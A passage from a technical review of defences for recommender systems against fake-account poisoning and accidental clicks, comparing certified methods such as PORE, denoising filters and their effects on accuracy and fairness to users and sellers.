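Having each recommender name more items raises the certified precision when there are one or two fake accounts. It also gives the attacker more votes from each sample that includes a fake account, so the guarantee holds against fewer fake accounts. Jia and colleagues therefore had each recommender name a single item in most of their experiments.

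### What PORE guarantees on film ratings

Jia and colleagues tested PORE with an item-based recommender and with BPR, hiding a quarter of each user's ratings. Without an attack, PORE's lists were about as good as those of a single model trained on all users. The table shows precision for lists of ten.

| Data and algorithm | Single model | PORE |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 |
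| MovieLens-100k, BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| MovieLens-1M, item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 |

These results used samples of 300 users on the smaller dataset and 1,000 on the larger one. The certificates used smaller default samples of 200 and 500 users, which tolerate more fake accounts. The two sets of results therefore come from different versions of PORE, although Jia and colleagues report that sample size made little difference to quality without an attack.

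The PORE paper shows certified precision only as curves. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023) later gave exact figures in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, which compares PORE with their own certificate on MovieLens-100k, using an item-based recommender. They hid 15% of each user's ratings instead of 25%, which leaves fewer films for the recommender to find and probably explains most of PORE's lower precision without an attack.

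| Fake accounts | Certified precision, PORE | Certified precision, Lai | Certified recall, PORE | Certified recall, Lai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Without an attack, a PORE list of ten contains about two films that the user went on to rate. With three fake accounts, PORE guarantees about one such film for every two users. With ten, it guarantees one for every seven users, about 7% of its original precision. These are lower limits, and a real attack might do much less damage. But ten accounts is only about 1% of this dataset's users, and Wang and colleagues, in their work on contrastive recommenders, describe 1% as the attack size usually assumed in poisoning research.

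With 100,000 samples of 200 users, each of the 943 users in MovieLens-100k appears in about 21,000 samples. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, training PORE takes about 21,000 times as much computing as training a single model. The recommenders can train in parallel. Jia and colleagues found that far fewer recommenders are enough for good recommendations when there is no attack, but the certificate requires the large number. On MovieLens-10M, they reduced the number to 1,000 because each recommender took longer to train.

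Guarantees are harder to obtain on larger sites. Suppose a site has a million users and wants to guarantee a single recommendation against fake accounts equal to 1% of them. More than about half of its samples would have to be free of fakes, which limits each sample to about 70 users. With 100,000 samples, each user would appear in only about seven, too few to estimate any shares. For each user to appear about 8,300 times, as on MovieLens-1M, the site would need more than 100 million samples and a recommender for each.

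Samples can be larger against the smallest recent attacks. Mao and colleagues used fake accounts equal to 0.05% of users, which would be 500 on the same site. Samples could then contain about 1,390 users, and each user would appear in about 139 of 100,000 samples.

### Limiting how much each fake account can rate

PORE's guarantees cover fake accounts that rate every item in the catalogue. On MovieLens-100k, one such account would add 1,682 ratings, equal to 1.7% of the genuine total. Jia and colleagues point out that a site could easily detect such an account, and suggest that limiting the ratings per fake account would give stronger guarantees.

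Lai and colleagues built such a limit into their certificate. They developed it for graph neural networks that sort the points of a graph into classes, such as research papers by subject, and then extended it to recommenders with a separate theorem. Instead of sampling a fixed number of users, their method deletes each user with probability q and each remaining rating with probability z, trains a recommender on what is left, and repeats. As in PORE, the recommenders then vote. If there are e fake accounts with at most d ratings each, the chance that a sample contains nothing from any of them is at least

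(q + (1 − q) × zᵈ)ᵉ

With q at 0.9, z at 0 and three fake accounts, this is 0.729, the same as in the PORE example. If z is 0.8, it rises to 0.755 when each fake account has ten ratings and to 0.941 when each has only one. However, deleting 80% of ratings also removes most of the genuine ones, so each recommender would learn from about 2% of the data.

The table's figures for Lai and colleagues' certificate assume at most ten ratings per fake account. The certificate's certified precision is 45% higher than PORE's with three fake accounts and 20% higher with ten. These figures don't apply to the attacks in most experiments, which give each fake account up to the average user's number of ratings, which is 106 in MovieLens-100k.

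A site could enforce its own limit by counting only the first few ratings from each new account. It would lose some genuine data, but the certificate's assumption would then hold for every new account.

### What a defender has to know

A defender who doesn't know how many fake accounts to expect can calculate r for one account, two, and so on until the guarantee falls to zero. The certificate doesn't show whether that number of accounts is high enough.

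The calculation also requires a clean table of ratings. If the site's data already contain fake accounts, they are counted as genuine, and the certificate covers only accounts that join later. An item that an earlier attack pushed into people's lists could even be certified to stay there. Jia and colleagues suggest that the clean table could be a sample from the same source as the real data, but a site would still need to find enough users it could trust.

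Both theorems cover only added accounts. They don't apply to attackers who take over existing accounts or pay real customers to change their ratings, or to misclicks already in the data.

### Promotion attacks

Jia and colleagues claim protection only against untargeted attacks, and a promotion attack can succeed by changing just one of a user's ten recommendations. They leave a certificate against promotion attacks to future work, and say it would need to put an upper limit on the number of genuine users who see the target item.

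PORE's theorem can already give a weak version of this guarantee for one user, because it can protect any set of items. A tester can choose every item except the target and require all ten recommendations to come from that set. The theorem's condition then requires the user's tenth item to lead the target by the full gap. If it does, the target can't enter the list.

This is very hard to achieve on the site with 1,000 users. If each recommender names one item, the ten items in a list share at most 0.10 of the votes, so the tenth has at most 0.010, which is less than the gap of 0.011 needed to cover a single fake account. If each recommender names ten items, the tenth could have a share of nearly 0.10 and the guarantee could cover up to six fake accounts, but only for users whose recommenders almost all name the same ten items.

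Later work doesn't appear to have filled this gap. Like PORE, Lai and colleagues' certificate for recommenders counts how many test items stay in the list, so it measures general quality. Zhang and colleagues' survey of papers up to 2025 describes only one method under certified training, and that method protects individual predictions instead of lists. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, could also provide guarantees.

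### Certificates for changes to an item's features

The method the survey describes comes from *Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations for Factorization Machines* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2020). A factorisation machine uses yes-or-no features, such as the user's identity and the item's category and tags, to predict whether a user will click on or buy an item. Its score is the sum of a constant, a weight w for each feature present, and the product of the two features' embeddings v for each pair present. If the score is positive, the model predicts that the user will choose the item.

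Suppose a model with a constant of −0.4 scores a crime novel for a reader. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding is a single number.

| Feature | Present | Weight w | Embedding v | Score if this feature flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader often buys crime novels | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Book is a crime novel | Yes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Book is a best-seller | Yes | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
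| Book is discounted | No | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.02 |

The constant and weights contribute −0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.3, and the pairs contribute 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.62, so the score is 0.92. The most damaging single flip lowers it to 0.16, which is still positive, so the prediction is certified against one flip. It is not certified against two, because two flips can lower the score to −0.2, for example if the record omits both that the reader buys crime novels and that the book is a best-seller.

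Trying every combination of feature flips works for four features, but 10,000 features have about 50 million pairs. Liu and colleagues instead calculate a limit, b, on how far the score can move towards the opposite prediction when at most p features flip. If the score plus b has the same sign as the score, no attack that flips at most p features can reverse the prediction. Because b may overstate the possible change, a prediction that fails this test could still be safe.

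They also use b in training:

loss = the sum over the training examples of ln(1 + exp(−y × (score + b)))

Here y is 1 if the user chose the item and −1 if not. If the reader bought the novel, the ordinary loss is 0.34. Setting b to −0.76, the worst change from one flip, raises the loss to 0.62, so training pushes the model to predict the purchase with a wider margin. The formula works less well for examples the model gets wrong. In the survey's version, b always moves the score towards the opposite prediction. When the model is wrong, the opposite prediction is correct, so b lowers the loss on the examples where the model most needs to improve.

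A certificate for feature changes suits a marketplace where sellers write their own tags and descriptions. It covers a model whose weights are fixed, so it gives no protection against fake accounts, which change the weights during training. It also covers only one prediction at a time, so a seller who can't turn a negative prediction into a positive one may still raise a product's score enough to move it above competitors in the list.

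## Comparing the defences and their cost in accuracy

Zhang and colleagues left certified methods out of the side-by-side test in their survey because the certificate for factorisation machines works only on those models. They compared defences from the other five families on the MIND news data, after removing readers with fewer than five clicks. They used two backbones, matrix factorisation and SASRec, a transformer-based sequential model. Some tests added a bandwagon attack, and others added random misclicks at a 10% rate.

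The two tables below give recommendation quality as NDCG@20, in percent, before and after the corruption. The target's exposure is how much the attack raised the target item's NDCG@20, so lower is better.

### Results under attack

| Backbone | Defence | Quality, no attack | Quality, attacked | Target's exposure | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | None | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.055 | 20 |
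| | GraphRfi | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.050 | 48 |
| | LLM4Dec | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.025 | not given |
| | APR | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.026 | 26 |
| | PamaCF | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.006 | 27 |
| SASRec | None | 6.50 | 6.34 | 0.083 | 197 |
| | GraphRfi | 6.35 | 6.29 | 0.067 | 311 |
| | LLM4Dec | 6.39 | 6.31 | 0.060 | not given |
| | APR | 6.14 | 6.09 | 0.088 | 246 |
| | LoRec | 6.52 | 6.72 | 0.003 | 261 |

With matrix factorisation, adversarial training on the embeddings protected the model without lowering recommendation quality. APR halved the target item's exposure and PamaCF cut it by 89%. With SASRec, APR left the target slightly more exposed than no defence, and ADVTrain, an adversarial method for sequential models, raised its exposure to 0.104. Zhang and colleagues suggest that perturbing the parameters disrupts how a sequential model predicts the next item from a user's history. LoRec, which weights whole accounts,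 cut the target's exposure by 96% with SASRec. Zhang and colleagues did not test PamaCF with SASRec or LoRec with matrix factorisation, so the table doesn't show whether either method would work with the other model.

PamaCF also kept the recommendations most stable. For 96% of users, the top recommendation after the attack had been in their top 50 before it, compared with 71% for undefended matrix factorisation and 61% for GraphRfi. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to detectors removing or down-weighting users, which changes the training data.

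However, the attack was weak. If the exposure figures are percentages, as the quality scores are, even undefended SASRec gave the target less than a thousandth of the exposure it would have had at the top of every list.

### Results with random misclicks

S³-Rec, the self-supervised method in the next table, hides items or item attributes in a user's history and trains the model to match the hidden parts with the rest.

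| Backbone | Defence | Quality, no added noise | Quality, 10% misclicks | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | None | 4.57 | 3.55 | 20 |
| | R1-norm | 4.01 | 3.29 | 21 |
| | ADT | 4.90 | 4.04 | 23 |
| | BOD | 5.16 | 4.60 | 49 |
| | DeCA | 5.19 | 4.21 | 29 |
| | PLD | 5.24 | 4.76 | 22 |
| SASRec | None | 6.50 | 5.46 | 197 |
| | R1-norm | 5.78 | 5.19 | 209 |
| | ADT | 6.00 | 5.49 | 213 |
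| | S³-Rec | 6.61 | 6.06 | 251 |
| | PLD | 6.60 | 6.08 | 208 |

Without added noise, PLD raised the quality score of matrix factorisation from 4.57 to 5.24. When Zhang and colleagues added misclicks, the model with PLD scored 4.76, still higher than the undefended model's score without them. PLD added about 8% to the training time per epoch, while BOD more than doubled it.

Relative measures of robustness can mislead. Matrix factorisation would have given readers worse recommendations with the R1-norm than without it, whether or not the data were noisy, even though misclicks cut its score by only 18% with the R1-norm and by 22% without it. With misclicks in the data, the model scored 3.29 with the R1-norm and 3.55 without it.

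A similar check applies to any defence that lowers quality on clean data. ADT lowered SASRec's score by 0.50 points without added noise and raised it by 0.03 points with misclicks. If a site were always in one of these two states, ADT would raise the average score only if misclicks were present more than 94% of the time.

The differences on SASRec are also small compared with the variation in its scores. Zhang and colleagues report ±0.33 for the undefended model without noise and ±0.51 with misclicks. PLD's gain of 0.10 on clean data could easily be chance, and its gain of 0.62 with misclicks is only a little larger than the variation.

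### What the test leaves open

Kaike Zhang led both the survey and the papers on LoRec, PamaCF and PLD, and LLM4Dec comes from a preprint of the LoRec paper. In all four tests, one of these methods had the highest quality on corrupted data, although PLD's lead over S³-Rec was negligible. Developers know how to tune their own methods, so other groups might not reproduce the ranking.

Testing with a bandwagon attack also favours LoRec, which trains on simulated bandwagon accounts. The earlier test on video-game purchases is better evidence of how well LoRec works, because it did about as well there against three attacks it had not trained on. The survey included no adaptive attacks, and its random misclicks lacked the structure of clickbait or shared accounts. All the survey's results come from one dataset.

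Zhang and colleagues trained matrix factorisation on a different schedule in the attack tests, so the matrix factorisation rows in the two tables can't be compared. PamaCF's rise from 0.69 to 0.71 is therefore weak evidence about a fully trained model. The undefended SASRec results before corruption are the same in both tables.

### Why a defence should cost accuracy

Any defence that removes or down-weights data will sometimes do so to genuine data, as Yang and colleagues found when they set SAID's minimum weight to zero. A penalty such as the R1-norm keeps all the data but restricts which models training can produce, and may rule out the best one. The R1-norm lowered quality on clean data by 12% for matrix factorisation and 11% for SASRec.

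Zhang and colleagues cite *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras and colleagues, 2018), an image-recognition paper that proves accuracy and robustness conflict for one invented type of data. A simplified version of that data has one strong clue that points to the right label 95% of the time and 10,000 weak clues that each point to it about 51% of the time.

Without an attack, an ordinary classifier is right 99.9% of the time because it adds up the faint clues, whose errors mostly cancel. But an attacker can shift each faint clue very slightly so that they all point to the wrong answer, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. A robust classifier has to ignore the faint clues and rely on the strong one, which a small shift can't reverse. It is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, so it is about five points less accurate than the ordinary classifier when there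 is no attack.

This proof covers evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters the input to a finished model. Fake accounts and misclicks instead alter the training data, and the finished model then serves real users whose tastes are unchanged. A defence that removes false training data can help the model match those tastes better, so the proof doesn't imply that resisting poisoning must reduce accuracy.

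### Why the cost sometimes disappears

PLD and DeCA most likely improved matrix factorisation on the "clean" data because those data already contained noise. Zhang and colleagues had added no misclicks, but the MIND records still include readers' own misclicks and clicks on clickbait. An undefended model fits these clicks too, so a defence can improve the model by preventing that.

The PLD paper, by Zhang and colleagues, shows how much the benefit depends on the model and the data. The table gives recall@20 without added noise.

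| Data | Matrix factorisation | With PLD | LightGCN | With PLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (visits to places) | 0.1486 | 0.1520 | 0.1553 | 0.1580 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 0.0621 | 0.0677 | 0.0665 | 0.0693 |
| MIND (news) | 0.0658 | 0.0769 | 0.0817 | 0.0837 |

PLD improved matrix factorisation by 17% on news data but only 2% on Gowalla, possibly because Gowalla records visits to places, which people seldom make by accident. It improved LightGCN by 2% to 4%, perhaps because LightGCN's averaging over neighbours already reduces the effect of accidental clicks.

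The other five methods in the same experiments often reduced accuracy. Across the three datasets and two backbones, they scored below the undefended model in 17 of 30 comparisons, and 12 of those 17 used LightGCN. Truncated loss scored below the undefended model in all six of its comparisons.

If the researchers stopped training the backbone too early or tuned it badly, a defence might improve the score by making up for that, even if it removed no noise. This could explain some of the gains.

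### Independent tests of denoising

Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *Are We Really Making Recommendations Robust?*, tested six existing denoising methods with four recommenders on three datasets. They kept misleading interactions in the training and validation data but removed them from the test data.

That split makes it hard to decide when to stop training. Researchers usually keep the version of the model with the lowest loss on the validation data, but if those data contain misleading interactions, that version may not be the best at predicting real preferences. Zeng and colleagues tried to correct for this in undefended models by ignoring the 20% of validation interactions with the highest loss.

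The table gives NDCG@20 for two of the four recommenders. GMF is a variant of matrix factorisation. The last column shows whichever of the six defences did best on the test data, so it overstates how well the defences perform.

| Data | Recommender | No defence | No defence, corrected validation | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | GMF | 0.0738 | 0.0826 | 0.0794 (reweighted loss) |
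| | LightGCN | 0.0858 | 0.0915 | 0.0907 (truncated loss) |
| Yelp | GMF | 0.0245 | 0.0240 | 0.0316 (DCF) |
| | LightGCN | 0.0302 | 0.0311 | 0.0321 (DCF) |
| Adressa (news) | GMF | 0.1233 | 0.1148 | 0.1234 (truncated loss) |
| | LightGCN | 0.1281 | 0.1171 | 0.1299 (UDT) |

No method did best in every case. On MovieLens, the corrected validation alone beat every defence on this measure with all four recommenders. On Yelp, it made little difference, while DCF improved GMF by 29%.

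On Adressa, where 61% of clicks are misleading, the correction lowered most scores and no defence gained more than 4%. Test scores fell as training continued, with or without a defence. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a good result on Adressa depended on happening to stop training early, and that current denoising methods are essentially ineffective at this level of noise.

They also found that many earlier papers trained for at most 10 epochs, which is too short for most models except on Adressa, and an undertrained backbone is easy to beat. They excluded BOD because its developers had evaluated it directly on the test data. If the survey's experiments used BOD in the same way, BOD's score of 5.16 with matrix factorisation may also be too high.

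Zeng, Lu and Zhang left PLD out of an earlier comparison because its paper used a different experimental setting, but tested it a year later in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (2026). They found that PLD lowered recall@50 from 0.138 to 0.089 with LightGCN and BPR on Yelp. The PLD paper had reported an increase from 0.127 to 0.133 on another version of the Yelp data.

The retest isn't decisive either. PLD's scores with GMF and cross-entropy on Amazon books and Yelp match the undefended model's to four decimal places on all eight measures. Runs with different training almost never agree that closely, so PLD probably had no effect in that configuration.

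Zeng and colleagues' two papers also report conflicting results for DCF. Both test it with GMF on Yelp data of the same size. In the 2025 paper, DCF raised recall@20 by 31%. In the 2026 paper, it lowered recall@50 by 22% with cross-entropy and raised it by 7% with BPR. A method's rank can therefore depend on settings unrelated to noise.

The finding for LightGCN is more consistent. In the 2026 tests with cross-entropy, undefended LightGCN had the highest recall@50 on both Amazon books and Yelp, beating even PAD, the denoising method that Zeng and colleagues proposed. This result deserves some extra weight because it goes against the paper's own method, though the paper reports single scores with no measure of variation.

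### Independent tests against attacks

There is less evidence on attack defences from other groups. *Towards Robust Recommendation* tests basic attacks on recommendation models with its ShillingREC library, but it doesn't rank defences. Most of the other evidence comes from researchers proposing a rival method, who have some reason to present older ones unfavourably. Examples include the results described earlier from Xu and colleagues on adversarial training and from Lai and colleagues on GraphRfi. All the results so far for PamaCF and LoRec come from the group that developed them.

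### Choosing a defence

Improving the backbone is worth trying before adding a defence, because it often helps more and takes less work to test. In Zeng and colleagues' 2026 experiments on Yelp, switching the loss from cross-entropy to BPR raised undefended GMF's recall@50 by 21% and LightGCN's by 14%. In the survey, undefended SASRec with misclicks scored 5.46, higher than the best defended matrix factorisation without misclicks (5.24), although each SASRec epoch took about ten times as long.

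The table suggests what to try next. The extra time is per epoch, compared with the same backbone undefended.

| System | Main threat | Try first | Extra time | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | Misclicks | Corrected validation, then PLD or reweighted loss | None, then about 10% | Mixed, since independent tests found both gains and losses |
| LightGCN | Misclicks | No filter | None | Fair, with similar results from two groups |
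| Sequential model | Misclicks | PLD | 5% | Thin, from one dataset and its developers |
| Matrix factorisation | Promotion by fake accounts | PamaCF | 32% | Thin, from its developers and against weak attacks |
| Sequential model | Promotion by fake accounts | LoRec | 32%, plus a language model | Thin, from its developers and without adaptive attacks |
| Small site with few expected fake accounts | Attacks on overall quality | PORE | Thousands of times the training | Strong within its limits, because it rests on a proof |

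The easiest useful step for the sites in the first three rows is to check whether the filter beats a properly tuned backbone over several training runs. A site that adopts PLD can start with a pool of five interactions and a τ of 0.05, which worked well on the MIND data. A news site where most clicks are misleading should probably collect better signals, such as reading time, before it tries any of these filters.

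If fake accounts are the main threat, a site without the computing power for PamaCF or LoRec can screen accounts once before training and send doubtful cases to a reviewer. A marketplace that builds recommendations from sellers' own descriptions also needs to check that text for manipulation, which none of the methods in the table does. GuardAgent does, but the evidence for it is also limited.

### Combining defences

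Combining two defences that rely on the same evidence can work worse than using one alone. Reweighted loss and corrected validation both treat a high loss as a sign of noise. When Zeng and colleagues combined them, NDCG@20 with GMF on MovieLens fell from 0.0794 to 0.0759, which they suggest is because the combination removes too much. The same correction raised DCF's score from 0.0668 to 0.0736, so each pair has to be tested.

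Defences that work at different levels should interfere less with each other. A site with a sequential recommender and both misclicks and fake accounts could use LoRec to weight each account and PLD to choose which of that account's clicks to train on. If their extra training times add up, each epoch would take about 38% longer. The survey tested the two only separately, so the benefit of combining them is a guess.

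Zhang and colleagues recommend research on combining purification with self-supervised learning, both of which did well against misclicks. A site that tries this with a contrastive method still needs to run the promotion test described earlier for contrastive models.

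## Effects on fairness to users and items

The scores used so far to compare defences are averages over all users, so a defence can raise them while giving some users worse recommendations or taking places in the lists away from some sellers. Experiments on whether defending a recommender also makes it fairer have had mixed results, although Zhang and colleagues state in their survey that robustness and fairness are "positively correlated".

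### Measuring fairness to users and to sellers

Most studies call a recommender fair to users if different groups of users get recommendations of similar quality. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, measure the difference as

user gap = | average quality for group 1 − average quality for group 2 |

One study trained LightGCN on listening records from Last.fm, a music service, for 319 men and 220 women. Its NDCG@50 was 26.01% for men and 23.86% for women, a gap of 2.15 points. Adding a penalty on the difference between the two groups' training losses reduced the gap to 0.13 points. Women's score hardly changed, at 23.87%, while men's fell to 23.74%. The gap shrank almost entirely because men got worse recommendations, so testers need each group's score as well as the gap.

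Fairness to sellers means that items get exposure in proportion to their merit:

exposure ratio = a group's share of all places in users' lists / the group's share of merit

A ratio below 1 means the group gets too little exposure. Merit is hard to measure. *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) uses the group's share of the catalogue, which treats every item as equally deserving. A site that wants to reward merit can use the group's share of genuine interactions instead.

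A group's exposure ratio can be very different depending on whether its exposure is compared with its share of the catalogue or its share of the ratings. In one set of Amazon ratings, the less popular 80% of products have 43% of the ratings. Matrix factorisation trained with BPR gives them 35% of the places in users' top-50 lists. Their exposure ratio is 0.44 by share of the catalogue and 0.83 by share of the ratings.

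Ratings are also a flawed measure of merit. People can only rate items they have come across, so past recommendations inflate popular items' share of ratings, and fake ratings inflate the share of whatever an attacker promotes. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing a recommender with and without a defence than as an exact target.

### The evidence behind the survey's claim

Zhang and colleagues base their argument on a similarity between fairness and robustness. A common definition of fairness requires that a prediction stay the same when a sensitive attribute such as gender changes, and adversarial training requires that it stay the same when the input changes slightly. In support, they cite *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021), which tested text classifiers. These can infer gender from the words in a text.

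The similarity does not hold for collaborative filtering. Matrix factorisation never receives a user's gender, so changing her recorded gender can't change her recommendations. The model may still serve women worse than men, for example because its training data includes fewer women. According to the survey, robustness in recommenders involves different concerns from fairness. Each defence therefore has to be tested separately to see whether it makes a recommender fairer.

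### Why APR favours popular items

APR, which trains a model to rank items correctly even when its embeddings are slightly disturbed, can make recommendations both more accurate and more concentrated. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* traces this to how BPR, the method APR builds on, draws its triples. The chosen item in each triple comes from the site's records and is often popular, while the unclicked item is drawn at random from the whole catalogue and is usually niche.

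In the Amazon data, the most popular 20% of products have 57.5% of the ratings. In 1,000 triples, training would push scores up and down roughly this often:

| Products | Pushes up | Pushes down |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular 20% | 575 | 200 |
| Other 80% | 425 | 800 |

If ratings were spread evenly, the popular 20% would get 200 pushes in each direction and the effects would roughly cancel.

With BPR, the imbalance stops mattering fairly soon because the updates shrink once the model ranks a triple correctly. After a few passes through the Amazon data, the factor that scales these updates, 1 − σ, was below 0.01 for more than 85% of the triples.

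APR adds a second push, whose size depends on how well the model ranks the triple after the disturbance. The disturbance keeps making triples hard to rank, so these pushes stay large. Even after 100 passes of APR, the factor for this second push was below 0.1 in fewer than 10% of the Amazon triples. Training therefore keeps raising popular items and lowering niche ones long after BPR would have almost stopped.

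The table compares the two methods on lists of 50 items. Novelty is higher when fewer users have chosen the recommended items, and coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's list.

| Measure | MovieLens-100K, BPR | MovieLens-100K, APR | Amazon, BPR | Amazon, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.387 | 0.397 | 0.208 | 0.213 |
| Novelty | 2.765 | 2.758 | 6.043 | 5.681 |
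| Coverage | 71.2% | 71.2% | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| Average popularity of recommended items | 176.6 | 177.3 | 106.6 | 131.3 |
| Places held by the less popular 80% | 28.9% | 28.4% | 35.4% | 28.3% |

On the Amazon data, about 220 products disappeared from everyone's lists. The average list of 50 held 14 of the less popular products instead of 18, and their exposure ratio, measured by ratings, fell from 0.83 to 0.67. Recall rose by 2.6%, so a site that checked only accuracy would have seen the change as an improvement.

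The changes on MovieLens were tiny, although its ratings are more concentrated than Amazon's, with 65% of them on the top 20% of films, so concentration alone can't explain the size of the effect. The paper suggests that sparse data make it worse, since Amazon users had rated only 0.8% of the possible user-product pairs, compared with 6.3% for MovieLens, but two datasets are too few to confirm this. PamaCF and VAT also train on disturbed embeddings, so they may have the same effect.

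### Loss-based filters and niche items

Filters that drop high-loss clicks can also favour popular items, since clicks on niche items tend to have high losses. Suppose a site has 200 clicks on niche items and 800 on popular ones, and its filter drops the 100 clicks with the highest loss. If 60 of these are on niche items and 40 on popular ones, niche items lose 30% of their clicks and popular items lose 5%. The ratio of popular to niche clicks rises from 4 to about 5.4.

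The harm from this depends on how many of the dropped clicks were mistakes. If one click in ten is a mistake in both groups, only 20 of the niche clicks are, so at least 40 of the 60 dropped niche clicks were genuine. At least 40 of the 80 mistaken clicks on popular items stay in the data.

Some users also lose more of their data than others. If the same rates apply to everyone, a reader who clicks only popular items loses 5% of her history, while one who splits her clicks equally between popular and niche items loses 17.5%.

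Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. If a filter gives less weight to clicks with higher losses, and niche items tend to have higher losses than popular ones, filtering always raises the ratio of popular to niche data. They stress that niche items may not have higher losses on every site. When they trained GMF on Yelp, satisfactory interactions with niche businesses had higher losses early in training than misleading interactions did, so a filter would have dropped those satisfactory interactions first.

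Zeng and colleagues also measured the recommendations of three backbone models on three datasets. Existing filters often gave lower coverage than no defence and spread recommendations less evenly across items, especially late in training. The paper presents these results only as curves, so the size of the drop is hard to state.

Their remedy, Popularity-Aware Denoising (PAD), filters clicks on popular items and mostly leaves niche items alone:

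weight = (1 − s) + s × p^α, where s = (the item's clicks / the most popular item's clicks)^η

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the click, α sets the strength of the filter and η sets how quickly protection grows as popularity falls. Zeng and colleagues mostly set α to 0.2 and η to 0.5. If p is 0.05, a click on the most popular item gets a weight of 0.55, the same as under reweighted loss. A click on an item with 1% as many clicks has an s of 0.1 and gets a weight of 0.95.

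The table shows recall@50 with GMF. Truncated loss was the best of the six other filters on all three datasets.

| Data | No defence | Truncated loss | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.1998 | 0.2065 | 0.2085 |
| Amazon books | 0.1222 | 0.1294 | 0.1369 |
| Yelp | 0.0857 | 0.0885 | 0.0971 |

On these data, protecting niche items did not reduce accuracy. In a separate test on MovieLens, a stronger filter (higher α) lowered coverage, and a higher η generally restored it with a milder effect on accuracy. PAD was less useful with LightGCN.

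Some of PAD's advantage may come from the corrected validation that Zeng and colleagues used to choose the final model. By their own argument, ignoring high-loss interactions discards many genuine interactions with niche items, so it could favour models that recommend popular ones.

PAD also assumes that mistakes concentrate on items the site shows often. That may be wrong for new items, since new videos at Kuaishou had unusually high clickbait scores. The experiments also did not include fake accounts. Attackers usually promote obscure items, and PAD would give fake clicks on those items nearly full weight until the items became popular.

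### Genuine users who look like fraudsters

A detector of fake accounts is unfair if it flags some kinds of genuine user more often than others. Some of the statistics that detectors use could have this effect. A taste for obscure items can count against an account in both RDMA and SemanticShield's second filter. Some detectors compare the length of a profile with the average, which makes very active customers stand out. GraphRfi uses the number of days between a user's first and last rating, which is small for anyone who has just joined.

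Measurements of these effects are hard to find. The false-alarm rates quoted earlier for FAP and SemanticShield are single figures for all genuine users, so they don't show differences between groups, which could be large. For example, if a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary customers and 5.5% of the 10% with unusual tastes, its overall false-alarm rate is only 1%, but more than half of the genuine customers it flags have unusual tastes.

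The closest evidence comes from a neighbouring field, the detection of fake reviews. In *Are Your Reviewers Being Treated Equally?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how graph neural networks detect suspicious reviewers more accurately in some groups than in others. They attribute part of the difference to smaller subgroups within each group. Their model learns to identify these subgroups and uses them to even out accuracy, and they tested it on three large sets of Yelp reviews. The study doesn't measure how often recommender defences flag new or very active customers.

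Wrongly flagging a customer also affects her recommendations. Once a site gives her data less weight, the model learns less about her tastes and about the items that people like her choose.

### Unfairness that attacks cause

Fake accounts are unfair to honest sellers because a promoted item displaces another. When Lai and colleagues attacked a recommender trained on Yelp data, their PDR defence freed at least one place for other businesses in the recommendation lists of about 39% of users.

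Attacks also harm some users more than others. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, measured this with real reviews suspected of being spam instead of simulated attacks. They trained matrix factorisation models with and without suspected spammers' reviews, then compared the models' rating errors for the remaining users.

| Data | Spammers among users | Error with spam | Error without spam | Genuine users worse off with spam |
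|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp restaurants | 20.3% | 1.039 | 1.034 | 26.6% |
| Yelp hotels | 14.9% | 1.124 | 1.125 | 4.0% |
| Amazon health | 4.1% | 1.056 | 1.053 | 5.6% |
| Amazon beauty | 3.3% | 0.871 | 0.901 | 0.7% |

Spam barely changed the average error on Yelp restaurants, but it made recommendations worse for more than a quarter of genuine users, about 7,300 people. In the restaurant and health data, the users who gained most from removing it were those who nearly always agreed with an item's average rating and those who often disagreed with it. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that spammers who rate far from the average distort predictions for the first group, while spammers who imitate the average distort predictions for the second.

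People with unusual tastes can gain a lot from an accurate detector, but an inaccurate one is especially likely to flag them. Shrestha and colleagues found that spammers and genuine users agreed with the average to a similar extent, so disagreement is a poor sign of fraud.

Removing the suspected spammers also raised the average prediction error on the Amazon beauty data by 3%. The rule for identifying them may be partly responsible. It counted a user as a spammer if even one of her four- or five-star reviews had 40% or less of its votes marked "helpful", so it probably caught some honest customers.

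*Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2019) compares attacks on users who have more ratings than the median with attacks on users who have fewer. Each attack tried to push one item into one user's top ten recommendations. The table shows how often attacks with 2 to 50 fake accounts succeeded, averaged over four recommenders.

| Data | What the attacker knows | Less active users | More active users |
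|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Some of the victim's preferences | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Yelp | Users similar to the victim | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| MovieLens-1M | Some of the victim's preferences | 21.1% | 12.1% |
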